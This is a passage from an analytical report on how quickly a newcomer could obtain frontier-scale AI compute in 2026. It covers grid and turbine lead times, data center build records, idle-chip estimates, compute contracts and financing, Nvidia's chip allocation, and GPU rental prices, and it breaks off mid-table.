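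Most of the current lead times come from two papers. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reviews how AI data centers connect to power grids around the world. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models ways of powering them in the United States. The most recent figure for gas turbines comes from the manufacturer GE Vernova. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

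| Step | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New grid connection | 2 to 10 years from planning, depending on the region | Song and colleagues |
| New gas turbines | 3 years at the fastest, 4 to 7 years on quoted waitlists | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Off-grid solar panels and batteries | 2 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Transformers and circuit breakers | Often several years | Newkirk and colleagues |
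| Construction of the data center | 18 to 36 months | Song and colleagues |
| Interior work, racks and network | About 5 months after the roof is complete | Epoch AI |
| Installing delivered chips in a finished building | Weeks to 3 months | Epoch AI, from CoreWeave's statements |

The transformer row has no precise figure, but Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

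Most of these steps can run in parallel. A developer can order chips and transformers on the day it buys the land, and contractors can put up walls while the grid operator studies the connection. Installation has to wait for all of them, so the schedule is roughly:

**time to first use = the longest of (power, building, chips) + installation and testing**

If a grid connection takes five years, halving an 18-month construction schedule means the finished building sits empty for longer. Song and colleagues report that some finished data centers could not connect to the grid.

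### Why the grid is slow

The wait for a power connection varies widely by region. Song and colleagues give lead times, from planning to connection, of 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Virginia, London and Frankfurt, 5 in Atlanta, 2.5 in Dallas and 2 in Mumbai. Grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and part of Canada have paused new applications. A newcomer who can build anywhere can therefore save years, but even the shortest of these lead times is far longer than the three-month deadline.

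Part of the delay is administrative. Grid operators traditionally handled applications in order of arrival, which encouraged developers to apply early and in several places for projects they might never build. Operators in Texas, Britain and elsewhere now give priority to projects that are ready to proceed. This does little for a buyer who has finance but no land or design yet.

The rest of the wait is for construction, since a new load may need new lines and substations. Some grids could still take more load than their rules imply, because operators usually check whether they could supply a new customer's maximum demand at the busiest moment of the year. Song and colleagues cite an American analysis which found that the grid could take 76 gigawatts of new load if those customers accepted small cuts, equal to 0.25% of annual peak demand. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern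 United States, has introduced a "Connect and Manage" program that lets large customers connect before upgrades are finished. Rules like this could shorten the wait considerably, though a data center would sometimes have to reduce its demand or run on its own power.

### Measured build times

Reported build times are hard to compare because they may be measured from the first plan, land clearing or the first equipment delivery, and may end at the first live rack or at full power. Ed Zitron, a strong critic of the AI industry, complains in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that people call incomplete projects "operational" once some parts have turned on.

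Epoch AI applies the same definitions to every site, using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures time from when land clearing or construction becomes visible. It records a site's first operation when there is evidence of live power, or of a finished building with power and cooling equipment. The final milestone is when the whole facility can draw one gigawatt. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that operation starts 150 days after the roof is completed.

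By this measure, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years in Epoch AI's first set of results in late 2025. The low end was a projection that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, would reach a gigawatt in February 2026, but the site was still short of that in April. Epoch AI's later records list it at about 560,000 H100e that month, or roughly 660 megawatts including cooling at its present efficiency. It had passed a gigawatt by September, so the actual time was between 13 and 19 months, which is still very fast for a site of that size.

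Colossus 2's first stage is a relevant precedent for a newcomer who wants only a reference cluster. Epoch AI's timeline for the site begins at the end of February 2025 and shows no capacity in early September, then 280,000 H100e by October 19, which is nearly a reference cluster in less than eight months. The same company's first Memphis site took 122 days to build, which Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* cites as the industry's record. For both projects, the company already had a relationship with Nvidia and a team that did little else.

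Ordinary projects take longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Song and colleagues give a similar or somewhat longer time for a typical data center, 18 to 36 months. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by the satellite monitoring vendor SynMax, covers 138 projects that account for 82% of the capacity added in the United States in 2025, and finds that build times have fallen by five months. That finding applies only to projects that break ground, so a site that waits four years for permission to connect would not raise the average.

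Sources disagree about how often data center projects run late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* relays a Financial Times report, based on SynMax's images, that some large projects due in 2026 would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies deny it. Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, rejects this estimate and says that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. SemiAnalysis's figure is compatible with the reported delays, since a building can be under construction and still be late.

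In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Abilene site would reach about a million H100e by the start of November and that Meta's Prometheus would reach the same level by October. Its latest ranking lists Abilene at 1,019,000 and Prometheus at 770,000. Epoch AI thinks its dates for record-setting sites are usually right to within three months, which is all the time a buyer on short notice has.

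### The largest sites and the next ones

Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers, excluding cooling). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, ahead of it on November 6 with 1,037 megawatts. The latest ranking puts Colossus 2 ahead again.

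| Site | User | IT power (MW) | H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 827 |

Between the November 6 ranking and the latest one, the estimate for Colossus 2 rose by 300 megawatts, more than a reference cluster needs. Some of that increase may be work that was finished earlier but became visible only during this period. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

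In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully greater capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site in Texas was due to reach 2 million H100e in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Colossus 2 has since grown by a third beyond the June projection, so Goodnight would be only modestly larger. All of these sites were already under construction, so a newcomer who breaks ground in December 2026 is unlikely to open anything comparable before them.

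### Why developers pay so much for early power

In November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues set out to explain why companies choose power that costs several times the grid price. They modeled a training center with 100,000 H100s at each of 4,317 locations across the continental United States. A server with eight H100s draws 7.3 kilowatts on average and 8.5 at most, and the cooling it needs each hour depends on local weather. The power system has to cover the center's peak demand of about 131 megawatts.

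The model then designs the cheapest system of each type that can supply the center in at least 99% of hours. The four types are a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two systems of solar panels and batteries, one using alternating current, as the grid does, and one using direct current throughout. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so the direct-current design avoids the equipment and energy losses of converting to alternating current and back, which makes it 18% cheaper on average than the alternating-current design.

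| Option | Time until it can supply power | Examples of cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state | $0.055 in Houston, $0.185 in southeastern California |
| Off-grid gas | 4 years, or 3 in an optimistic case | $0.25–0.30 for small plants, much less for large ones |
| Off-grid solar, direct current | 2 years | $0.27 in West Texas |
| Off-grid solar, alternating current | 2 years | $0.33 in West Texas |

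The cost of solar depends heavily on the longest cloudy spell, since the batteries have to last through it. Two places with nearly the same annual sunlight, one in dry Colorado and one in foggy northern California, come out at $0.21 and $0.61. On ordinary cost the grid is usually cheapest. Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing that the developer loses while it waits:

**speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of the power system + rental value of idle chips) ÷ electricity delivered**

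They discount future amounts at 7% a year and value each hour an H100 sits idle at $2.40, a market rental price. At that rate, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a month loses about $175 million. If cooling adds a tenth to the servers' average draw, the center uses about 0.88 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and an extra $0.20 per kilowatt-hour would cost about $175 million a year. Getting power one month sooner is therefore worth about as much as paying that extra $0.20 for a year.

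With this adjustment, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in 15%. If gas plants can be ready in three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations and gas in 35%. The grid is still cheapest in places such as East Texas, where electricity is cheap and the wait is about three years.

The direction of this result seems right for both me-too buyers and incumbents, but its size is doubtful. The calculation assumes that the developer already owns the chips and leaves them idle. A developer who expects a five-year wait would order the chips later, lose only the profit it could have made in the meantime, and end up with better chips. The rental price is also uncertain over five years. Newkirk and colleagues test this and find that solar beats the grid in the median location as long as an H100-hour is worth more than $1.61, so rents could fall by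 a third without reversing the result there.

The study has other weaknesses, some favoring the grid and some favoring solar. Its grid waiting times are based on the queue for new power plants, because comparable data on large customers don't exist, so the real wait for those customers could be shorter or longer. It leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes grid power look cheaper than it is. It also assumes a mature supply of direct-current equipment, though some of the protective devices are not yet on the market and nobody has proved the whole design at 100 megawatts. Solar plants of this size also need hundreds to thousands of acres.

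For a newcomer, the two-year wait matters more than the price. Paying five times the grid price for speed can be rational, but even the fastest new power system in the study takes eight times as long as short notice allows.

### Turbines and air permits

Gas turbines are the usual way to power a data center without a grid connection, but the queue for them is long. GE Vernova's backlog is 116 gigawatts, enough for about 300 plants that could each power a reference cluster. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* points to some slowing in new orders, which would eventually shorten the queue but wouldn't speed up delivery of a turbine ordered today.

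Rented and second-hand turbines are available much sooner, and some developers have used them to start before their grid connection is ready. Newkirk and colleagues accept that this works in the near term but expect continued building to exhaust the supply. The turbines are often small, so a large site needs dozens.

According to Epoch AI's account of American permitting, a site also needs an air quality permit for gas turbines, whether they are its main supply or its backup, and normally needs one for diesel backup generators. Under federal law, an agency has up to a year after receiving a complete application to decide on a large new source of air pollution, and construction has to wait for the decision. Operators have sometimes treated trailer-mounted turbines as portable equipment, which can be exempt from this process if it stays for less than a year. Regulators and residents have disputed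 that interpretation, and a plant that runs for longer needs a permit anyway. TechSpot mentions that turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

### A schedule for one reference cluster

A reference cluster of 325,000 H100e built with GB200s fills nearly 1,800 racks of 72 chips and needs 268 megawatts of IT power. To account for cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners, so the whole facility would need about 320 megawatts if a hyperscaler owned it and 375 if a newcomer did.

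Figures from operating sites support this estimate. The cluster would need 275 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2's 845 watts per H100e, and 412 megawatts with New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips, which is nearly as much as with H100s. So the choice of chip can determine whether a cluster fits into a given building.

In Epoch AI's cost model, such a site costs about $10 billion, with $7 billion for computers and network and $3 billion for the building, land and utilities. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a slightly higher cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, with about the same split.

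Suppose the buyer decides in December 2026 and the chips arrive whenever the building is ready for them.

| Route | Power | Building | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered building | Already live | Finished | January to March 2027 |
| On-site gas with new turbines | 4 years at the fastest, 5 to 6 for 2031 delivery | 18–36 months, in parallel | Early 2031 to late 2032 |
| New grid connection | 2.5 years in Dallas, 7 in Virginia | 18–36 months, in parallel | Mid-2029 to early 2034 |

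The gas row uses the speed-to-power study's assumption that 30% of plant construction, about a year's work, has to wait for the turbines. If the buyer rented turbines instead, the cluster could start in autumn 2027, provided the buyer found enough of them, got permits quickly and matched the pace of Colossus 2's first stage. On a more ordinary building schedule, it would start in 2028 or 2029, about as soon as with off-grid solar.

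Only the powered building meets the three-month deadline, and only narrowly. CoreWeave's installation times fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, but installing 1,800 racks at once may take longer. According to Ambition Capital, xAI went from the first rack to training in 19 days, and nobody else is known to have matched that. If the building has a roof but no interior, Epoch AI's five-month allowance is the better estimate.

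Buildings of this kind are also scarce. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many existing data centers can't handle the power density of AI racks without extensive retrofits. The former Foxconn plant at Lordstown already has a substation, but an old factory still lacks the cooling AI racks need. In mid-2026, six sites in Epoch AI's records had at least 325,000 H100e in operation, and all six had named users. The records cover less than half of the world's AI compute, but they concentrate on the largest sites, so there are probably few others this big.

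### Chips in warehouses

If data centers take longer to build than chips, uninstalled chips should accumulate. Ed Zitron claims in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (September 2026) that more than $200 billion of GPUs sit in warehouses and that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by companies that "take years to install" the chips.

At any time, some chips have left the factory but are not yet in use, and their total value is roughly the rate of sales multiplied by the delay before first use. From July to September 2025, Nvidia sold computing capacity equivalent to about 2.4 million H100s. At $43,000 per B300, which has the capacity of about 2.5 H100s, those sales come to around $40 billion. If the capacity it sold grew 2.5-fold over the next year while each dollar bought 30% more computing, sales reached about $78 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

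| Delay between Nvidia's sale and first use | Value of chips not yet running, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $78 billion |
| 6 months | $144 billion |
| 9 months | $200 billion |
| 2 years | $380 billion |

Zitron's total therefore corresponds to an average delay of nine months. That is longer than the three to six months that Epoch AI assumed, but it is possible if many buildings were late. His claim about years of delay fits his total less well, because a typical delay of two years would make the idle stock nearly twice as large as he says. The extrapolated sales and every figure in the table are uncertain, but a fast-growing industry would have a large stock of chips that aren't running yet even if nothing had gone wrong.

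The balance-sheet item "construction in progress" records what a company has spent on assets that are not yet ready for use. The total includes servers still being installed, but also unfinished buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, and capitalised labour and interest, so anyone using it to look for idle chips can easily misread it. When an asset is ready, the company moves it to another line and starts to depreciate it.

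The total can't be read as spending on GPUs alone. Epoch AI puts the cost of each gigawatt of IT power at $26 billion for computers and network and $12 billion for construction. If a company pays for construction evenly over two years, each construction dollar stays in the account for a year on average. If the computers stay there for three to six months, they make up only a third to a half of the balance, and the rest is concrete, transformers and labour.

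Zitron's best evidence concerns Microsoft. He and The Guardian obtained data showing about 2.2 million chips, which he values at around $50 billion, with roughly 2 gigawatts of capacity. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were for AI-specific chips. The 2-gigawatt figure is plausible, since four large Microsoft sites in Epoch AI's records came to about 1.55 million H100e in mid-2026 and would need at least 1.3 gigawatts. It is a good reason to distrust announcements of "gigawatts added" as a measure of AI capacity. But the figure covers installed chips, and to show that Microsoft is warehousing chips, Zitron would also need to know how many it bought. He quotes Nadella's remark about inventory as a description of the present, but the remark was eleven months old by then and began with "you may".

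CoreWeave's statements count against Zitron's claim, though less than they first appear to. CoreWeave markets itself on speed, and it measures installation time from delivery, which often comes well after Nvidia has recorded the sale. A company that accepts delivery only when a building is ready would report short installation times even if its chips had waited for months elsewhere. Satellite records can't resolve the question either. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks hold 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%, and the remaining chips could be running in smaller buildings or sitting in boxes.

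A stock of chips worth $80 billion to $150 billion seems more likely than $200 billion, with much of it in transit, in server factories or partly installed. But if Zitron is right, chips are easier to get than one would expect from the factory queues, because an owner with nowhere to plug them in might agree to sell. The newcomer would still need a warm shell, and would be competing for it with the companies that already own the chips.

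## Contracts and company filings on reserved capacity

AI companies reserve much of the world's new computing capacity before it is built, partly because lenders want to see a customer before they finance chips and buildings. A large data center therefore usually has a tenant by the time it opens.

### From a lab's promise to a chip order

According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. A separate company created solely for this deal borrows money from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. Anthropic therefore did not have to raise the roughly $35 billion that the systems cost. Investors committed $34.5 billion and are releasing it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.

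The lenders had little evidence that Anthropic, a young company, could keep paying for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips and so profits from each system, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charge 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Part of that gap exists because the lenders Broadcom backs are also repaid first.

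Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data center capacity for Fluidstack, a neocloud that will supply it to Anthropic. Investors lent the money before construction began, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent. The initial lease at one of the five sites, Lake Mariner, lasts ten years.

Chipmakers also buy supplies in advance. Nvidia (2026) reported that its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mostly for memory and manufacturing facilities. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the November figure as $390 billion. A year earlier it was $50.3 billion, according to a copy of the company's filing in *Wiki/Primary documents*. Nvidia spent about $29 billion to produce what it sold in the quarter to October 2026, so $390 billion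 would cover more than three years at that rate, or less if sales keep growing. Nvidia has also signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the computer.

These commitments are Nvidia's promises to buy, which it can make without having a customer for the resulting chips. They don't prove that the chips are already sold, although people often cite them as proof. Nvidia could sell the chips to anybody, and it can cancel or reschedule some of the orders before they become firm. The commitments are a bigger problem for a newcomer who wants chips from a smaller designer, which has to compete with Nvidia for the same memory.

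### What a customer signs

Most large contracts are take-or-pay. Anthropic, for example, must pay Google and Amazon the difference if it spends less than an agreed minimum with them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is slightly looser, since Anthropic can also drop any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

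Sellers also ask for prepayment and a minimum contract length. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus put typical prepayments at 15% to 25% of a contract's value. In spring 2026, the company reportedly raised its prices by 20% and its minimum term from one year to three. The longer term matters far more to a newcomer than the higher price, as an example shows, using the reference cluster of 325,000 H100s and a starting price of $2 per GPU-hour.

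| Terms | Total the buyer must promise |
|---|---|
| 90 days at $2.00 | $1.4 billion |
| One year at $2.00 | $5.7 billion |
| One year at $2.40 | $6.8 billion |
| Three years at $2.40 | $20.5 billion |

A buyer with $5 billion could pay the deposit of $3 billion to $5 billion on the three-year contract, but would need credit for the rest. It would also have to persuade CoreWeave that it could still pay in 2029.

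The right to sublet would greatly reduce the buyer's possible loss. After a 90-day training run, the buyer would have 33 months left on its contract, worth about $18.8 billion. If it could sublet the chips for what it was paying, the run would cost only $1.7 billion. If rents fell by a quarter, it would lose another $4.7 billion. Anyone who signs such a contract for a single run is therefore also betting on the price of chips. The cloud company may also not allow subletting. CoreWeave set these terms in a seller's market, and with rents falling by November, a newcomer could probably negotiate a shorter contract.

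### Promises in dollars

A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Sean. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports a backlog of $132.5 billion for CoreWeave. Microsoft reported $625 billion for the end of 2025, with about 45% from OpenAI and an average duration of roughly two and a half years. Google's cloud business reported $240 billion for the same date, and Oracle reported $523 billion for the end of November 2025. The Microsoft, Google and Oracle figures are a year old and probably much too low now, since Amazon's backlog more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026.

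Buyers' filings are more useful than sellers' because they give the terms.

| Promise | Amount | Period | What can be cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| Anthropic to Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Everything, but only after a serious breach by Amazon |
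| Anthropic to Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Undelivered capacity, or everything after a breach by Microsoft |
| Anthropic to all suppliers | $900.9 billion | To 2045 | Varies by contract |
| Nvidia to its suppliers | $390 billion | The next several years | Some orders, until they become firm |
| Nvidia to AI clouds | $36 billion | Typically six years | The clouds can withdraw the capacity |

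OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The shorter period explains some of the difference, but the larger figure also included plans that OpenAI could still change.

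Most of the money in these commitments is for later years, so the amounts don't show how many chips are unavailable now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and that about half falls due after 2030. The chips for that later half have not been made yet. CoreWeave's backlog is ten times the revenue it expects for 2026, so most of it must also be for later years.

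Adding up the companies' figures would count some capacity more than once. Anthropic's commitment to buy capacity from Microsoft appears in both Anthropic's commitments and Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft rents some of its GPUs from other companies, and if it uses those for Anthropic, the same capacity is also counted in a third company's backlog. Microsoft told investors in October that some of this rented capacity was arriving late.

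The number of chips a contract pays for also depends on the hourly price. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year, which pays for about 630,000 H100e running all year at $2 per H100e-hour, or 1.3 million at $1. Newer chips deliver more computing per dollar, so the same contract could pay for far more H100e in 2035 than in 2026.

Even the totals for one company depend on what the analyst includes. On the day Anthropic first filed, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases, while the headline of *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a figure between the two. Two days later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic also expects to use another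 $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031, but it left this out of its table of obligations, and none of the official totals include it.

The payments due within a year are the best guide to the competition a newcomer faces now. At $1 to $2 an hour, those payments of $70.7 billion would rent 4 to 8 million H100e for a year, or 10% to 26% of the chips running in late 2026. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the money will go to capacity that opens partway through the year. It is still a large share for a single company, though it leaves most of the world's chips to others.

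### How Nvidia chooses among buyers

When Nvidia has too few chips to meet demand, it chooses which customers get them rather than auctioning them. In August 2026 it said it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints". Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to "allocate fairly", and that it made no sense to allocate chips to a customer whose data center wasn't ready. By that standard, a newcomer without a powered data center has a weak claim to chips, however much it offers to pay.

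A record of orders also helps. Nvidia says it secures inputs when it has "visibility into customer demand", which favors customers who tell it years ahead what they will buy. Its revenue is concentrated among such customers, three of which accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. These three buy directly from Nvidia and may be server manufacturers or distributors, so the percentages don't show who uses the chips.

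Nvidia's data center revenue by type of user is more encouraging for a newcomer. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Everybody else accounted for $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year before. The computers and network for a reference cluster cost about $7 billion, or 15% of that $47.5 billion. Some of the chips sold to everybody else are out of reach, however, because hyperscalers also rent from the smaller clouds that bought them.

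Nvidia also gives selected customers financial support that helps them buy its hardware. By July 2026 it held $99 billion of shares in other companies and had promised to invest $25 billion more. It guarantees up to $3.5 billion of some neoclouds' data center leases. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a site in Ohio, where the first of nine phases should open in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. In exchange, the site will use almost only Nvidia's hardware. If OpenAI needs a guarantor for a lease, an unknown company with no revenue will need one too, or will have to pay in advance.

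Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that customers feared Nvidia would slow their deliveries if it learned they were talking to competitors. Ross had a commercial interest in this claim and was reporting other people's fears. But Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that year that authorities in the European Union, Britain and China had asked how it allocated supply. In June 2024, France's competition authority raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in AI-focused cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

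The investments also make demand harder to judge. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported concerns that such "circular" deals could overstate real demand. Huang defended the deals by saying they ensured that the leading AI models ran on Nvidia's chips. That aim may help some newcomers. The hyperscalers design their own chips, so Nvidia has good reason to cultivate other customers, particularly any that might train a leading model.

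### Whether cash solves the financing problem

A new neocloud can't buy chips without a loan, but lenders want a signed customer first, and customers prefer a provider that already has chips. Nvidia says AI clouds and model makers have plenty of demand but no access to "investment-grade financing capacity", meaning loans on the terms the safest companies get.

Usually a company with better credit solves this circular problem by backing the deal. Google and Broadcom did this for Anthropic's suppliers. Forkast describes another case in which J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) because one party to the deal was a seven-month-old startup. Nvidia has promised to rent $36 billion of capacity from selected neoclouds, so they have a customer from the start.

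Even established neoclouds pay heavy interest on their debts. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had a net interest expense of $846 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, and it lost $709 million. An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) called the company "a structurally challenged business".

A buyer with enough cash avoids this circular problem because it needs no lender and, since it will use the chips itself, no customer. But this gives it little advantage over the leading labs, which can also raise money. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

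Epoch AI published that analysis in August 2026, and in its case study Google and Broadcom backed the loans. A neocloud without such backing might have a site and an agreed delivery of chips but be unable to pay for the chips. A newcomer could offer to pay in return for using the cluster first. This is probably the best use of cash, and it becomes more promising when lenders turn cautious.

### How reserved capacity becomes available

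The strongest evidence that not all capacity is reserved comes from Anthropic, which spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments between July and September 2026, about half its compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Even at $7 an hour, that sum would rent a reference cluster for the whole quarter.

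So a large buyer could get frontier-scale capacity without a long commitment in the summer of 2026, when the market was still tight. But Anthropic was not a newcomer, and it may have bought from many suppliers in amounts too small for one training run. The $5.0 billion total may also include its lease from SpaceX. That lease costs $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If the lease is included, up to three-quarters of the total came from a single deal.

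Labs are likely to keep competing for compute that is available at short notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay for them if demand is weak. When demand is higher, as it usually should be, Anthropic will be short of compute and have the revenue to outbid a newcomer.

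Reserved capacity can become available when contracts expire, but in a fast-growing market few contracts are close to expiring. Suppose that rented capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as the total capacity of all AI chips recently did, and that each contract starts when its chips come online. With one-year contracts, about 13% of capacity would come up for renewal every quarter. With three-year contracts, only about 1% would, because companies installed far fewer chips three years ago than they do today. If other providers adopted CoreWeave's new minimum contract length, newcomers would eventually lose most of the capacity they could hope to rent as other customers' contracts expire, and what remained would be old chips.

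A newcomer could pay a customer to give up its reservation, at a price that depends on what the customer earns from the chips. Kahn reports that Anthropic says it makes more than $2 of revenue for every $1 it spends on computing infrastructure. If it gave up capacity that costs $1, it would lose about $2 of revenue, so it would want at least $1 on top of what the capacity costs. The newcomer would then pay at least twice the contract rate, or at least $2.8 billion instead of $1.4 billion for the reference run. A company with spare capacity would accept much less.

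If a large customer stopped paying, its suppliers would have the first chance to take over its capacity. Broadcom could assume Anthropic's TPU lease or arrange for the racks to be sold, and Google could assume Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner. Both would probably have a use or a customer for the capacity. A new buyer might have a better chance with a neocloud that had no such backer, though the neocloud's lenders would want to keep its paying customers.

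**Capacity that Nvidia rents.** Neoclouds that rent capacity to Nvidia can withdraw it and sell it to someone else for more, although the agreements nominally last six years. The agreements come to $6 billion in Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year, which begins in February 2027. That is enough to rent about 340,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. The capacity is spread across several companies, so it would not be a single cluster, and other customers will want it too. But it is a rare case of frontier-scale capacity that its owners can sell to a higher bidder.

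### Buying the whole company

Under US law, a cash buyer could take over a listed neocloud, and the compute it owns, within three months of deciding to buy it if nobody objects. The parties to a large merger normally notify the competition authorities and wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer made directly to shareholders. Such an offer must stay open for at least 20 business days. Authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information, and a foreign buyer may also face a security review.

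Actual deals have been slower or less certain. CoreWeave agreed in July 2025 to buy Core Scientific, a data center company it already rented from, for about $9 billion in shares. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer at the end of October, after some argued it was too low. A group of investors that included Nvidia, Microsoft and xAI agreed in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion and expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2026. SpaceX announced its takeover of xAI in February 2026 as already complete, but Elon Musk controlled both companies.

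Core Scientific and Aligned mainly owned buildings and power connections, so a newcomer that bought either would still have needed chips. Neoclouds have chips, but a buyer of CoreWeave would also have to provide $132.5 billion of service already promised to customers. The best company to buy would be one with a large cluster and few customers, such as an AI developer whose own models had failed to sell.

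## Rental prices and availability from 2023 to 2026

Some capacity is always outside the long contracts, and a newcomer can try to rent it at the market price. In October 2025, an H100 cost about $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract, and neoclouds competed for customers. By March 2026, the same contract cost $2.35 and there was almost nothing left to rent. Rents for newer chips kept climbing until the autumn, then fell in November. These published prices mostly come from purchases far smaller than a frontier cluster, so they may not show what a frontier cluster would cost.

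### What the price series measure

Cloud companies post list prices for on-demand chips, which customers can start and stop renting when they like. These prices are easy to collect but lag behind demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, explains that a provider usually fixes its on-demand price and watches how many chips customers rent. The provider raises the price only when all the chips are rented and it expects them to stay rented, so availability changes before the price does.

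Most rental money goes into contracts of six months or more, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately. SemiAnalysis surveys over 100 neoclouds, buyers and other participants each month about what they pay, and checks the answers against completed deals, some of which it arranged itself. Ornn, a price-data company, builds its index from the prices of completed short-term rentals.

| Series | What it records | Who sells it |
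|---|---|---|
| List prices | What a provider asks for on-demand chips | The providers themselves |
| SemiAnalysis one-year H100 index | Middle half of surveyed contract prices, with 25% paid in advance | SemiAnalysis, free for this contract only |
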